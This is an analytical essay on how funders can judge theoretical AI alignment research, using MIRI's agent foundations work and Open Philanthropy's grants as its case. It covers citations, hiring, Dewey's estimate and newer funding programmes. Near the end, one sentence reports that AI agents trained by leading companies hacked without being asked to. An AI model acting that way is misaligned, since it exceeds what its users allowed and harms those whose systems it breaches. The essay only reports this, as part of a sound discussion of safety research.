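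Uptake overstates progress when a topic is fashionable, when one funder pays both the originators and the adopters, or when a method offers students an easy route to publication. Papers close to everyday problems, such as the safety of self-driving cars, also have far more potential readers than papers about idealised reasoners, so a difference in their citation counts may be unrelated to which would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

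Other researchers took up MIRI's work less than its quality alone would have led them to, for several reasons. MIRI deliberately avoided academic pressure to publish and chose problems that academics neglected. After it decided in 2018 to keep most new results private, outsiders could not build on much of what it did. Apart from blog posts, the database's only MIRI entries for 2020 were papers that had first appeared as preprints years earlier. A funder who saw this drop as a loss of interest would have been mistaking the effect of the secrecy policy for a judgment of the work.

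MIRI also left outsiders unclear about what the theory was for, which made it hard to adopt. riceissa reviewed the public debate and found that it wasn't even clear what people disagreed about. Richard Ngo, who had criticised the research, said he had sometimes found afterwards that his objections missed what the researchers cared about.

Finally, good work may go unused for years. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. Neglected researchers often cite this example, but it is easy to misuse. People remember Mendel because biologists eventually recognised his work, and nobody keeps track of the papers from 1866 that were rightly ignored. The possibility of delay is a reason for funders to be less confident that unused work is worthless, but it isn't evidence that any particular unused paper is good.

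### What to count, and after how long

A funder should count independent groups instead of papers, because one enthusiast can write many papers. It should record the ties each group had to the original researchers when it first used the work, since people who like a theory often end up working with its inventors. It should also check whether each new paper's argument would still hold without the theory. If it would, the paper cites the theory but doesn't build on it.

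Asking researchers why they took up the work can help a funder judge its relevance. If one group used logical induction to find a fault in a working system, that would be better evidence of a benefit to safety than if ten groups proved further theorems about logical induction.

How much the absence of uptake should count depends on how long the funder has waited. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a funder starts with a 20% estimate that a theory is valuable and watches for an extension by an independent group:

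| Years since publication | Valuable theories extended by then | Other theories extended by then | Estimate if nobody has extended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 19% |
| 5 | 40% | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 70% | 14% | 8% |

An extension would raise the estimate to about 56% at any of these dates, because valuable theories are five times as likely as others to have one at each date. A funder has to wait for the lack of an extension to become informative, but can take an extension into account as soon as it appears.

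Actual delays support waiting at least five years. Critch's paper and "Cheating Death in Damascus" each took about three years to get from a public draft to a journal, and anyone who wanted to build on them also needed time for their own research. Open Philanthropy renewed its support 13 months after "Logical Induction" appeared, which was too early for a lack of extensions to mean much. Oesterheld and colleagues' paper came out almost seven years after the theorem, and more than three years after the last of Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI.

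## Treating recruiting success as evidence of progress

Joining a research group usually requires a bigger sacrifice than extending its theory from outside. A recruit with good alternatives gives up another career and may waste years if the theory leads nowhere, so they have a strong reason to study the work first. If several able people study it closely and then join, a funder who can't judge the theory might reasonably have more confidence in it.

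In 2016 Open Philanthropy valued recruitment for a different reason. It expected its grant to increase the number of technical researchers who think carefully about AI safety, mostly without drawing them away from places where they might do more good, such as the leading AI laboratories. That is a benefit even if the theory fails, because the recruits can move to other safety research, but it isn't evidence that the theory is succeeding.

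### MIRI's hiring up to 2020

In 2016, Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant that would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI (2016) still hoped to double its research team with the $500,000 it received, a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson, and continued support from others. A year later, donations had grown so much that MIRI (2017) could expand quickly if it found suitable people, and it began looking for exceptional software engineers. It aimed to hire about ten research staff in 2018 and 2019.

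MIRI (2018) described its recruiting as its "biggest-ever hiring push". It had added two researchers by late 2018 and three by May 2019. In December 2019 MIRI reported that it had added eight, and that a ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20. It expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

MIRI nearly reached its overall goal, but it hired fewer engineers than predicted. In November 2018 Buck Shlegeris, who worked on recruiting, expected it to hire about ten within a year, and it hired about five. Speaking for himself, he said he had come to think MIRI should be pickier, because small differences in competence seemed to make large differences in output. He also wanted to be more confident that people would do well with little direction. MIRI also often tried people out as interns before offering them a job, so hiring lagged behind the number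 of promising candidates.

If he was right, hiring was slow because of MIRI's judgment of the candidates, so the delay is weak evidence of their opinion of MIRI. A headcount reflects both judgments without separating them. In *AIRCS Workshop*, an applicant called Arthur describes going to one of MIRI's recruiting workshops specifically to get a job, which he didn't get. A count of hires leaves him out, though his wish to join was the same kind of evidence as a new employee's. It also leaves out anyone who studied the work and turned down an offer.

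### What recruits knew about the research

MIRI's secrecy after November 2018 undermined the main reason for treating a recruit's decision to join as evidence of progress, which was that the recruit could judge the research first. Candidates could read about logical induction and decision theory, but they couldn't study most of the newer research before joining, even though MIRI was expanding largely to pursue it. MIRI acknowledged that it would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, but didn't mention that funders would also learn less from a researcher's decision to join.

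Interns may have seen more of the private work. In 2018 MIRI hosted nine research interns for an average of about two and a half months. By May 2019 it wanted to hire three of them and had made formal offers to two. If those two had worked on the private research, their answers would have been better evidence of progress than the decision of someone who knew only the published papers.

Most recruits had also spent time hearing MIRI's case. Its hires typically came from AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of free four-and-a-half-day workshops that introduced people to the dangers of AI and to the work of MIRI and other groups. Of the people who attended the eight workshops in 2018, one joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to other safety organisations.

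It is reasonable to teach people about a problem before asking them to work on it, and if MIRI's ideas are hard to understand quickly, some able people will change their minds as they learn more. Soares wrote that many of MIRI's eventual supporters first found its outlook weird, silly or wrong, and came to agree with it over months or years. He allowed that they might have been taken in by "false-but-compelling ideas". A funder who looks only at the staff can't tell whether they came to understand the problem better or were misled, because most of the people who heard the same arguments and remained unconvinced went elsewhere.

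Applications are even weaker evidence. MIRI ran a summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. The programme had 50 applicants for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018. But applying takes little effort, and a summer on AI safety may appeal to people with no opinion about agent foundations.

### Joining for the mission

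People may also join because they fear what advanced AI will do, even if they doubt that the theory will work. MIRI's 2018 appeal to engineers offered a chance to improve humanity's odds of survival, and Soares warned that MIRI would be "a pretty terrible deal if all you wanted was a job".

The more a recruit cares about the mission, the less a funder learns about the theory from the recruit's decision to join. Suppose one programmer mainly wants a good career and would give it up only for research with at least a 30% chance of making AI safer, while another thinks AI may kill everyone and would settle for 2%. If the first joins, a funder learns that somebody who looked at the research puts its chances at 30% or more. If the second joins, the funder learns only that the recruit puts them at 2% or more, and Dewey had already put them at about 10% for highly reliable agent design.

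How much recruits give up also matters. MIRI used some of its extra money to raise the salaries of staff it had been paying well below market rates, and offered more competitive wages to interns, especially engineers. Better pay is fair to staff and probably attracts stronger candidates. But a programmer who takes a large pay cut to join shows more confidence than one who is paid nearly as well as before.

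### When the funder pays for the hires

MIRI spent about $2.1 million in 2017, $3.75 million in 2018 and $6 million in 2019. Recruiting was the largest use of the unexpected donations from 2017, ahead of new offices and higher salaries. Open Philanthropy provided about 27% of what MIRI raised in 2018, so other donors paid for much of the early growth. By 2020 Open Philanthropy was covering more than half of MIRI's spending. It had also funded CFAR, which helped run the recruiting workshops.

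A new hire shows that the institute could pay a salary and that someone accepted the job. The funder already knows about the money, so the hire is evidence of the programme's value only to the extent that valuable programmes find people more often than worthless ones with the same budget.

Suppose that, given the money, a valuable programme reaches its hiring target 70% of the time and a worthless one 60% of the time. Reaching the target has a likelihood ratio of about 1.17, which raises a 10% estimate that the programme is valuable to 11.5%. A funder who forgets that it paid for the hires might treat them as a much stronger sign, with a ratio of 3, and move to 25%. If the higher estimate leads to another grant, which pays for more hires, the mistake compounds:

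| Successful rounds of grants and hiring | Estimate with a ratio of 1.17 | Estimate with a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 13% | 50% |
| 3 | 15% | 75% |

After three rounds the funder would be fairly confident in the programme, mainly because of its own spending.

The budget can produce the same circle even if no one's opinion of the theory changes. MIRI spent most of its money on salaries and expected its costs to rise in proportion to the size of its team. If a funder covers a fixed share of the budget, each hire raises the next grant. Open Philanthropy sized its 2017 grant roughly this way.

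MIRI's hires were somewhat informative, because money doesn't guarantee good candidates. If an institute has the money and makes many offers but still can't persuade anyone suitable to join, it has a problem its funder should know about.

### Recruits who worked on something else

Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, was probably the most impressive outsider to join during the hiring push. MIRI hired him to pursue his own interest in programming languages that are both highly reliable and efficient. Soares thought the goal very ambitious and said he would feel better about the world if such languages existed. Kmett also gave practical advice on MIRI's engineering projects and helped it recruit through his contacts. His arrival showed that MIRI could offer a talented person freedom and interesting colleagues, but it showed much less about his opinion of agent foundations. Any recruits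 he brought in came partly because of his own reputation.

Evan Hubinger, who was an intern at MIRI and then a researcher there, planned to work on "amplification", an approach associated with Christiano in which an AI system helps people supervise its own training. His biggest project of 2020 compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI that relied on methods like those already in use. By then MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most proposals from outside the institute. A funder could reasonably count Hubinger's work as a benefit of supporting MIRI, but would be wrong to treat it as an endorsement of MIRI's own theory.

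This variety was partly deliberate. MIRI had a flat management structure and let its mathematicians follow their own views of the problem. In 2018 it offered to fund, or help find funding for, deep new ideas about alignment from people who weren't interested in its agenda. This freedom may be good for research, but it means a job title at MIRI doesn't show what someone believed in.

### Departures in 2020 and 2024

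A year after MIRI reported its eight hires, the research it had been expanding for had largely failed. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that some of the people who had worked on it left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them best, some tried to rescue the research, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI didn't name those who left or say where they were going.

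Recruiting had therefore gone almost to plan while the research was in trouble. In the same post that announced the eight hires, Soares had written that progress in 2019 was slower than expected and that he was disappointed not to have more exciting results. A funder interested in progress should have given that warning more weight than the number of hires. Recruiting success was misleading evidence of progress in this case, though one failed programme isn't enough to show that it always is.

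Total staff numbers later became even less useful as evidence of progress. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) says it began retreating from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and spent much of the year before the update hiring and training new staff. By then its focus was on informing policymakers and the public, so its staff could grow while its work on theory shrank.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had started the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group with separate funding, before deciding to end the team's work at MIRI. Garrabrant and the others planned to continue as independent researchers.

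The team's sponsors had lost faith in the theory, though a funder who saw only that the team had gone might conclude that its members had. The sponsors' loss of faith is serious evidence against the theory, because they had promoted the work for years and had good reason to defend it. The newsletter still praised what the team had done, and a member of MIRI's staff commented that he thought it was good for the world that the research existed, although the leadership had too little hope in it to keep supporting it.

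The researchers' own choices were more favourable to the theory. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding, but still expected to continue working on agent foundations, mainly on the problem of trust between intelligent systems. Continuing without a salary is stronger evidence of belief than accepting one. But this was one person's choice, and after years in such a specialised field he may have had fewer attractive alternatives than a new recruit. Several people inside and outside MIRI had also advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing.

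### Better questions about recruits

A funder could learn more by asking about offers than about hires. If two institutes each hire eight researchers, but one made ten offers and the other made forty, the second has probably had more trouble convincing people who looked closely, unless the refusals were about pay or moving. MIRI already tracked what happened to its workshop participants, so it could have recorded the reasons for refusals with little extra work. The funder would do best to ask the people who refused, since they may be franker with a funder than with the institute they turned down.

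Recruiting is most informative when a candidate chooses between two safety groups. In 2018 MIRI named three other teams working on technical alignment, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone with offers from MIRI and one of these teams could serve the same mission in either place, so their choice would be a better guide to the research. The funder would still have to ask whether salary, location or colleagues had decided it. A recruit from outside MIRI's circle who could explain which result had changed their mind would be better evidence than several who had accepted its premises before reading the theory.

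Funders can also learn from how long people keep working on the theory itself, whoever employs them. Garrabrant was still working on agent foundations in 2024, more than eight years after MIRI hired him. Demski had stayed with it too, though around the end of 2018 he moved away from classical decision theory towards theories of learning. Asking a researcher about a change like that can tell a funder what stopped working, which length of service doesn't show.

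Recruits' work is better evidence of progress than their joining, so it made sense for the funder to ask for newer staff's papers in 2016. Staff growth and research output can also diverge. Early in 2018 Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI would make that year on agent foundations, and he later scored the published results against his predictions. The results fell short in three of five categories and matched in the other two. MIRI warned that these scores weren't a good guide to its overall progress, because more of the work had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. For a funder without access to that work, the scores were still more relevant to the theory than MIRI's hiring of three researchers in the same period.

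The best evidence that MIRI recruited well is logical induction, which two recent recruits, Garrabrant and Critch, helped produce. It was a good reason to trust MIRI's ability to judge talent. But a funder that had already raised its estimate of the theory because of that result shouldn't raise it again because of the hiring.

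## Combining the signals and setting the size of a grant

A funder who has collected reviews, opinions and other signs must combine them into one judgement and then choose the size of the grant. Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* is the most explicit published attempt to combine them. He gave about a 20% chance that this research, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. Accounting for the other research lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he considered the right figure for a funding decision.

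Both figures are estimates of the research's relevance, assuming it succeeds on its own terms, so neither an impressive theorem nor successful hiring could have raised them much. To get the overall chance that the research helps, a funder would also need the chance that it succeeds, which Dewey didn't estimate.

Dewey didn't claim much precision. MIRI's staff, his colleagues and the technical advisers had commented on a draft, and many of them disagreed with his numbers or with one another. He thought it very likely that some of his judgements were wrong even on the evidence he already had, but he didn't know which. He published them anyway so that people outside this group could correct him.

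### How each sign entered Dewey's estimate

Dewey first estimated the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI systems at 25%, with a question mark. He based this on his failed search for a precedent and on researchers who had told him how hard it would be to relate the leading systems to a complete set of axioms. He also worried, though he had gathered no evidence on this point, that developers would have to approximate the theory to use it and might lose the properties that made it attractive.

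Dewey then considered the shortage of advocates among AI researchers, a concern that included the expert reviews and the advisers' opinions. The two concerns together brought him to 20%. Going from 25% to 20% changes the odds from 1:3 to 1:4, a likelihood ratio of 0.75. The missing advocates may have had an even smaller effect, because part of the drop may reflect the possibility that a theory applies to a system without doing much to align it. A small reduction was reasonable because the 25% already partly reflected the advisers' doubts. They had told Dewey that the theory was especially unlikely to apply to systems like those of 2017.

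Dewey wrote that the optimism of MIRI's staff, and of some others in the effective altruism community, significantly raised the minimum credence he was willing to give the theory. Unlike a likelihood ratio, a minimum changes the estimate only if the other evidence supports a lower figure, in which case the minimum becomes the estimate. Dewey didn't say what his minimum was, so readers can't tell whether his arguments led him to 10% or supported a lower figure and he stayed at 10% out of respect for MIRI.

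The largest reduction came from a rival approach, which Dewey called learning to reason from humans. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It should also notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation and check with people before acting. Dewey quoted Christiano's argument that a roughly correct model of human wishes would be enough for the system to ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, and that their answers would correct the remaining errors.

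Dewey was about 75% confident, again with a question mark, that this approach was more promising. He was not more confident because little work had been done on it, because a system far more capable than people might be harder to align if its rules of reasoning were learned, and because some of MIRI's topics, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for the approach.

He didn't show how 75% turned 20% into 10%. If the theory were worthless whenever the rival approach worked, and the rival had a 75% chance of working, the result would be

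0.25 × 0.20 = 5%

To account for the remaining five percentage points, MIRI's theory would need about a 7% chance of helping even when the rival works. That is plausible, but the final figure depends a lot on this step, which he left unexplained.

A commenter under the essay worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. The commenter estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise usefully, since he was already writing code, and that the problems found so far would also be problems for MIRI. A logical inductor, for example, has reliability problems similar to those of machine learning. His reply is a fair defence of the comparison, though he was defending his own approach, which Dewey was recommending.

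### When several signs repeat one judgement

Many of Dewey's reasons came from the same few people. He said the technical advisers' assessment was probably his biggest piece of evidence about the missing advocates. The advisers also influenced his view of whether the theory would apply, and he based his view of the rival approach heavily on the writing of one of them, Christiano.

The result depends heavily on whether the signs are independent. Suppose a funder starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and receives three favourable signs with a likelihood ratio of 3 each. If they are independent, the odds become 27 to 9, or 75%. If all three repeat one person's judgement, the funder should multiply by 3 only once, which gives 3 to 9, or 25%.

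Real opinions usually fall somewhere between these cases. Imagine a judge who praises 60% of valuable research and 20% of the rest. Two other people each have some chance of simply copying the first judge, and otherwise form their own opinion with the same accuracy. All three praise the research:

| Chance that each later judge copies the first | Estimate after three favourable opinions |
|---|---|
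| 0% | 75% |
| 25% | 51% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 75% | 30% |
| 100% | 25% |

Even a modest amount of copying removes much of the value of the extra opinions. But if the second judge isn't impressed by research that the first one praised, the second can't have been copying, so the funder can give that opinion full weight.

The four technical advisers' doubts about relevance were far from independent, though copying is too strong a word. The advisers were also close to the funder. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on agent foundations, quotes a disclosure Open Philanthropy published with a later grant to OpenAI, which said that Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. In a group this close, Christiano's greater optimism about MIRI is more informative than another expression of doubt would have been.

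The external reviewers were more independent, since Open Philanthropy chose them for their subject knowledge. But they mainly judged progress, and they may have shared the habits of academic computer science.

Support from the wider community was probably the least independent evidence. The online writing behind Dewey's good opinion of MIRI came from a handful of websites, including MIRI's own. Many of MIRI's admirers had learned about AI risk from the same websites, so the support of a hundred of them might add little to the opinion of one who had studied the research carefully.

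Dissent is more useful here too. One commenter under *What just happened?* came up with the main result of an early paper on cooperation between programs and still loves the subject, but sees little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI systems now in development. The commenter wouldn't say whether the field deserves money. A funder should take these doubts more seriously than similar ones from someone who never liked the theory.

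### Why a 10% chance justified some support

Dewey said he was excited to support at least some of the research, because other funders were likely to neglect it. A grant for a popular topic might only replace someone else's money. MIRI could also put more money to use quickly, while other technical safety grants took a lot of Open Philanthropy's scarce staff time.

He wanted enough work to continue for people to learn whether the theory applied to advanced AI, and for other researchers to have chances to come across it and perhaps become advocates. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

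It is consistent to support a group and doubt that it should grow. Suppose it costs 2 units to keep a programme going at its present size, and the programme has a 10% chance of being valuable. If it is valuable, there is a 50% chance that the work will reveal this in time for a benefit worth 100. The expected benefit is

0.10 × 0.50 × 100 = 5

Suppose that doubling the programme costs another 2 units but raises the chance of finding out only from 50% to 60%. The extra expected benefit is 1 unit, which is less than the extra cost, so the original 2 units are worth spending but the doubling isn't. These figures are invented, but a funder could estimate the real ones by asking which result, in which year, would change its mind.

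This reasoning is weak if nobody says what counts as finding out, because the programme can then be called promising indefinitely. In 2016, Open Philanthropy set a limit by saying it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later if it saw no stronger case that the research was valuable. The favourable review in 2017 strengthened the case somewhat, but Open Philanthropy reported no further strengthening when it made the grants of 2019 and 2020.

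### How a judgement became $500,000

Dewey's estimate came a year after the first grant, so it didn't determine that grant's size. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found limited progress and doubted the work's relevance, and Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for any figure between $0 and $1.5 million a year.

MIRI's budget set the upper end of the range for the grant. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve. Soares said that with a budget of $3–4 million and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising and put any further money into prizes for solving open problems. That budget would pay for 9 core researchers and 4 to 8 supporting ones. A grant of $1.5 million a year would have provided much of the money MIRI needed to reach that target. Open Philanthropy rejected this option mainly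 because it had doubts about the research.

Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for having described the alignment problem early. But they couldn't determine from the reviews whether to give $300,000 or $800,000. To choose between such sums on the merits of the research, a funder has to estimate what each extra amount would buy. Open Philanthropy had such an estimate for the largest option but published none for the sums in between.

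Open Philanthropy chose to grant MIRI $500,000 because it thought this amount would most accurately signal its attitude. It saw substantial value in MIRI but didn't endorse the institute strongly enough to meet all its needs. The amount was also similar to what it expected to give higher-end academic researchers in the field, though not the best funded of them. Open Philanthropy added that this didn't mean it valued MIRI's research as highly as theirs, because a substantial part of the value it saw in MIRI came from the institute's other work.

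Open Philanthropy had reason to think about the signal its grant would send, since donors were watching and MIRI's expected income already covered most of its costs. But it couldn't convey several opinions with one number. Readers who saw only the amount would naturally compare MIRI's research with that of the academics, a comparison Open Philanthropy had warned against. The signal also changes with a funder's other grants, as it had for Open Philanthropy by 2017.

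### What the next funder can learn from a grant

Several reasons for the 2016 grant were unrelated to progress in the theory. Open Philanthropy wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing and encourage its unusually pessimistic view of AI safety, because it thought the field would benefit from people who looked for ways standard approaches could fail. It credited MIRI with helping other organisations start, including the Center for Applied Rationality. It shared MIRI's values, and MIRI was ready to spend the money. It also wanted to compensate senior staff for the time they had spent on the review, and expected to ask them for much more advice.

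All these reasons would have applied even if every paper had been poor, so the grant is almost no evidence about the theory. If Open Philanthropy would have made some grant 95% of the time after good reviews and 85% of the time after bad ones, the likelihood ratio in favor of good reviews is about 1.1.

The amount was more informative, and it was evidence in the opposite direction. Open Philanthropy had considered giving three times as much per year and decided against it because of the research. A donor who knew this should have taken the $500,000 as bad news about the theory, though it would probably have seemed like good news to anyone who knew only that a careful funder had given that much.

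People who have the full explanation can still misread a grant. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that the $500,000 was "to a significant extent" a participation grant, meaning payment for MIRI's time. Open Philanthropy had written that paying for MIRI's time was only part of its thinking and wouldn't justify the full amount.

Ngo's larger complaint is that Karnofsky first dismissed MIRI partly because it lacked impressive endorsements, then sized his grants by conventional prestige. The Future of Life Institute received about twice as much as MIRI, and Russell's centre at Berkeley about ten times as much. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI, and MIRI got less than a tenth of the total. Ngo thinks MIRI's foresight was strong evidence that it understood the problem, and that a funder willing to back long shots should have funded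 it "to excess".

The pattern is real, but prestige doesn't explain all of it. Even the largest grant to MIRI that Open Philanthropy considered in 2016 was much smaller than the grant to Russell's centre, and MIRI would have spent money beyond its target budget on prizes. Ngo also accuses Dewey of deferring to the taste of researchers who didn't yet take the risk seriously. That is partly true of Dewey's concern about attracting new people to the field, but his main evidence came from advisers he believed understood why alignment mattered.

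Ngo is harder to answer when he argues that Open Philanthropy influenced what people came to regard as AI alignment by funding other approaches much more generously. Later funders looking for experts would then have found mostly people who worked on those approaches. If they thought little of agent foundations, their opinion partly reflected the earlier grants, much as MIRI's success in hiring partly reflected the money it had received.

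His readers also disagreed about what more money would have bought. Wei Dai, a long-time participant in these debates, argued that more funding in 2016 would have supported a plan for MIRI to build advanced AI itself with a small team. His evidence was a plan MIRI had stated around 2013 and what someone who worked there between 2015 and 2017 later told him. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, and replied that the plan's first step was to solve agent foundations anyway. Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support, so it had to judge MIRI's plans as well as its theory.

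### What funders ask for in 2025 and 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund with public, philanthropic and company backers. UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025) gives five criteria. For comparison, the last column below is a guess at how MIRI's 2014 agenda would have done:

| Criterion | What applicants have to show | MIRI's 2014 agenda |
|---|---|---|
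| Relevant | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims | Clear problems, disputed connection to safety |
| Feasible | Clear methods and a realistic budget and timetable | Weak, because nobody could date the results |
| Innovative | More than a small improvement on existing work | Strong |
| Actionable | Tangible outputs and a route to practical use | Weak |
| Likely to deliver | Expertise, a track record and justified costs | Mixed |

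These criteria make it harder for applicants to win funding through brilliance alone, because AISI asks about relevance and practical use separately. They could also exclude basic science whose uses nobody can foresee, and Dewey understood MIRI's best argument as a case for that kind of research. AISI does invite theory, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* orders its topics roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. But theorists have to describe a path to application before they know what they will prove.

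Over 800 people or groups applied in the first round, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the first stage, when reviewers had only a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then worked with an assigned expert, called a research sponsor, to improve their plans. A panel that didn't include the sponsors assessed the final versions. This was sensible, because the sponsors would have been judging proposals they had helped to write. But their help means that a persuasive case for a project's relevance is weaker evidence that the applicants came up with that case themselves.

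Once a project begins, AISI usually pays monthly in arrears after reports on milestones, and requires a final evaluation. This reduces the need to trust a researcher's reputation, which MIRI's funders had to rely on after 2018. The arrangement suits experiments better than theory, because a theorist can work well for a year and find only that an idea fails. AISI had expected to open another round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year.

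OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million. Its reasons, given in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, resemble Dewey's case for backing neglected work. If today's main methods stop working on more capable systems, OpenAI wants others to have done "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". It matters that the work is uncorrelated because a second approach adds nothing if it would fail for the same reason as the first. If two approaches each have a 10% chance of success and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%.

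Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given much larger sums to single groups. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Resolution, a nonprofit established in June 2026, gets a base of $108 million for rigorous alignment research and a further $52 million that depends on its hiring success and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive called it the funder's largest technical safety grant so far. The full grant is about 11 times the total of the four general grants to MIRI.

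Making part of the money depend on hiring helps a funder avoid paying for posts that nobody fills. But $108 million makes it much easier to hire people, so the second payment wouldn't show that the research is going well. A funder could add a condition about results. Resolution says it will look for evidence of why alignment is hard as well as for solutions, so a convincing negative result could also meet that condition.

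Coefficient also uses narrower tests. Its 2025 request for proposals, issued when it was still called Open Philanthropy, covered 21 research directions, including theoretical approaches. The accompanying guide set eligibility criteria for some topics. For example, applicants who wanted to study inputs that make language models misbehave without instructing them to had to focus on cases in which the models misbehave competently. Other researchers can run such inputs and see what happens, so judging the work depends much less on the applicant's reputation.

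The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports more mathematical work through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams with expertise in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, or proving that a system meets a specification. A computer can check such a proof, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes safe behaviour.

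The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported MIRI in 2025 with matching funds, which link a grant to what other donors give. Matching can show that an organisation has wider support. But if those donors give because of the match, the funder learns little from their gifts.

### Testing theory on trained models

Theories about AI can now fail in ways that experts didn't predict. Rif Saurous, a graduate student in a leading machine learning laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002, describes an example in a note that Ngo reprints in *What just happened?*. Researchers there believed that a learning system would generalise well only if they limited its capacity to fit the data. In problems with few dimensions, a function that fits a lot of data exactly has to swing wildly between the points. They didn't realise that in problems with many dimensions, the swings can occur where there are no data.

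They largely dismissed the idea that neural networks were the way forward. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, showed them good results, but they couldn't reproduce the results themselves. They preferred methods that were easier to train and had better theory, and each advantage seemed to confirm the other. About ten years later, faster hardware helped others show that this judgment was wrong. They were able people with sound theorems, but a funder who asked several of them for advice would have heard much the same mistake from each.

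Dewey's preferred approach, learning from human feedback, has also been tested. Ngo reports in the second part of *What just happened?* that OpenAI trained language models this way, and raters preferred the results from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a 175-billion-parameter model without the training. This supports Dewey's guess that the approach wasn't far beyond the methods of his time. A funder no longer has to rely on Christiano's arguments to believe that the training changes what models do.

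However, the experiment tested whether people liked the answers, not whether a much more capable system would be safe. Ngo points out that Christiano's theoretical case relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, while the engineers added reinforcement learning because it worked better. By 2026, AI agents trained by leading companies had hacked without being asked to. Human feedback has proved useful, but Dewey's hope that it would make advanced AI safe remains in doubt.

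Ngo also accepts that developers have come much closer to advanced AI without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. This weakens the part of Dewey's estimate that relied on future systems being different from those of 2017. Suppose that in 2017 there was a 60% chance that advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of the time, and that the theory had a 5% chance of applying if it did and a 55% chance if it didn't. Those figures reproduce Dewey's 25%. If the chance of resemblance is now 90%, the same calculation gives 10%. Ngo would dispute the 5%, because he thinks agent foundations might help people align neural networks that others have built without it.

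One of the Alignment Project's grants will pay for a more direct test of a theory. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying Energy Conserving Descent, an optimiser (a procedure that adjusts a model during training) that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. Existing optimisers can produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli expect the solutions that Energy Conserving Descent reaches to follow a known probability distribution. According to UK AISI, they will try the method at a meaningful scale and test whether its predictability lets them steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

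The test hadn't happened yet when AISI announced the grant, so there was no result to judge. But the test can replace the sign Dewey relied on most, advisers' opinions about whether a theory would apply to real systems. If trained models don't follow the predicted distribution, the theory fails in practice, whatever its mathematical merits. If they follow it but the researchers can't steer them, the theory describes training correctly but doesn't help with alignment. Faster training alone wouldn't show that the theory helps with alignment, because it would be just as useful to a developer with no interest in safety.
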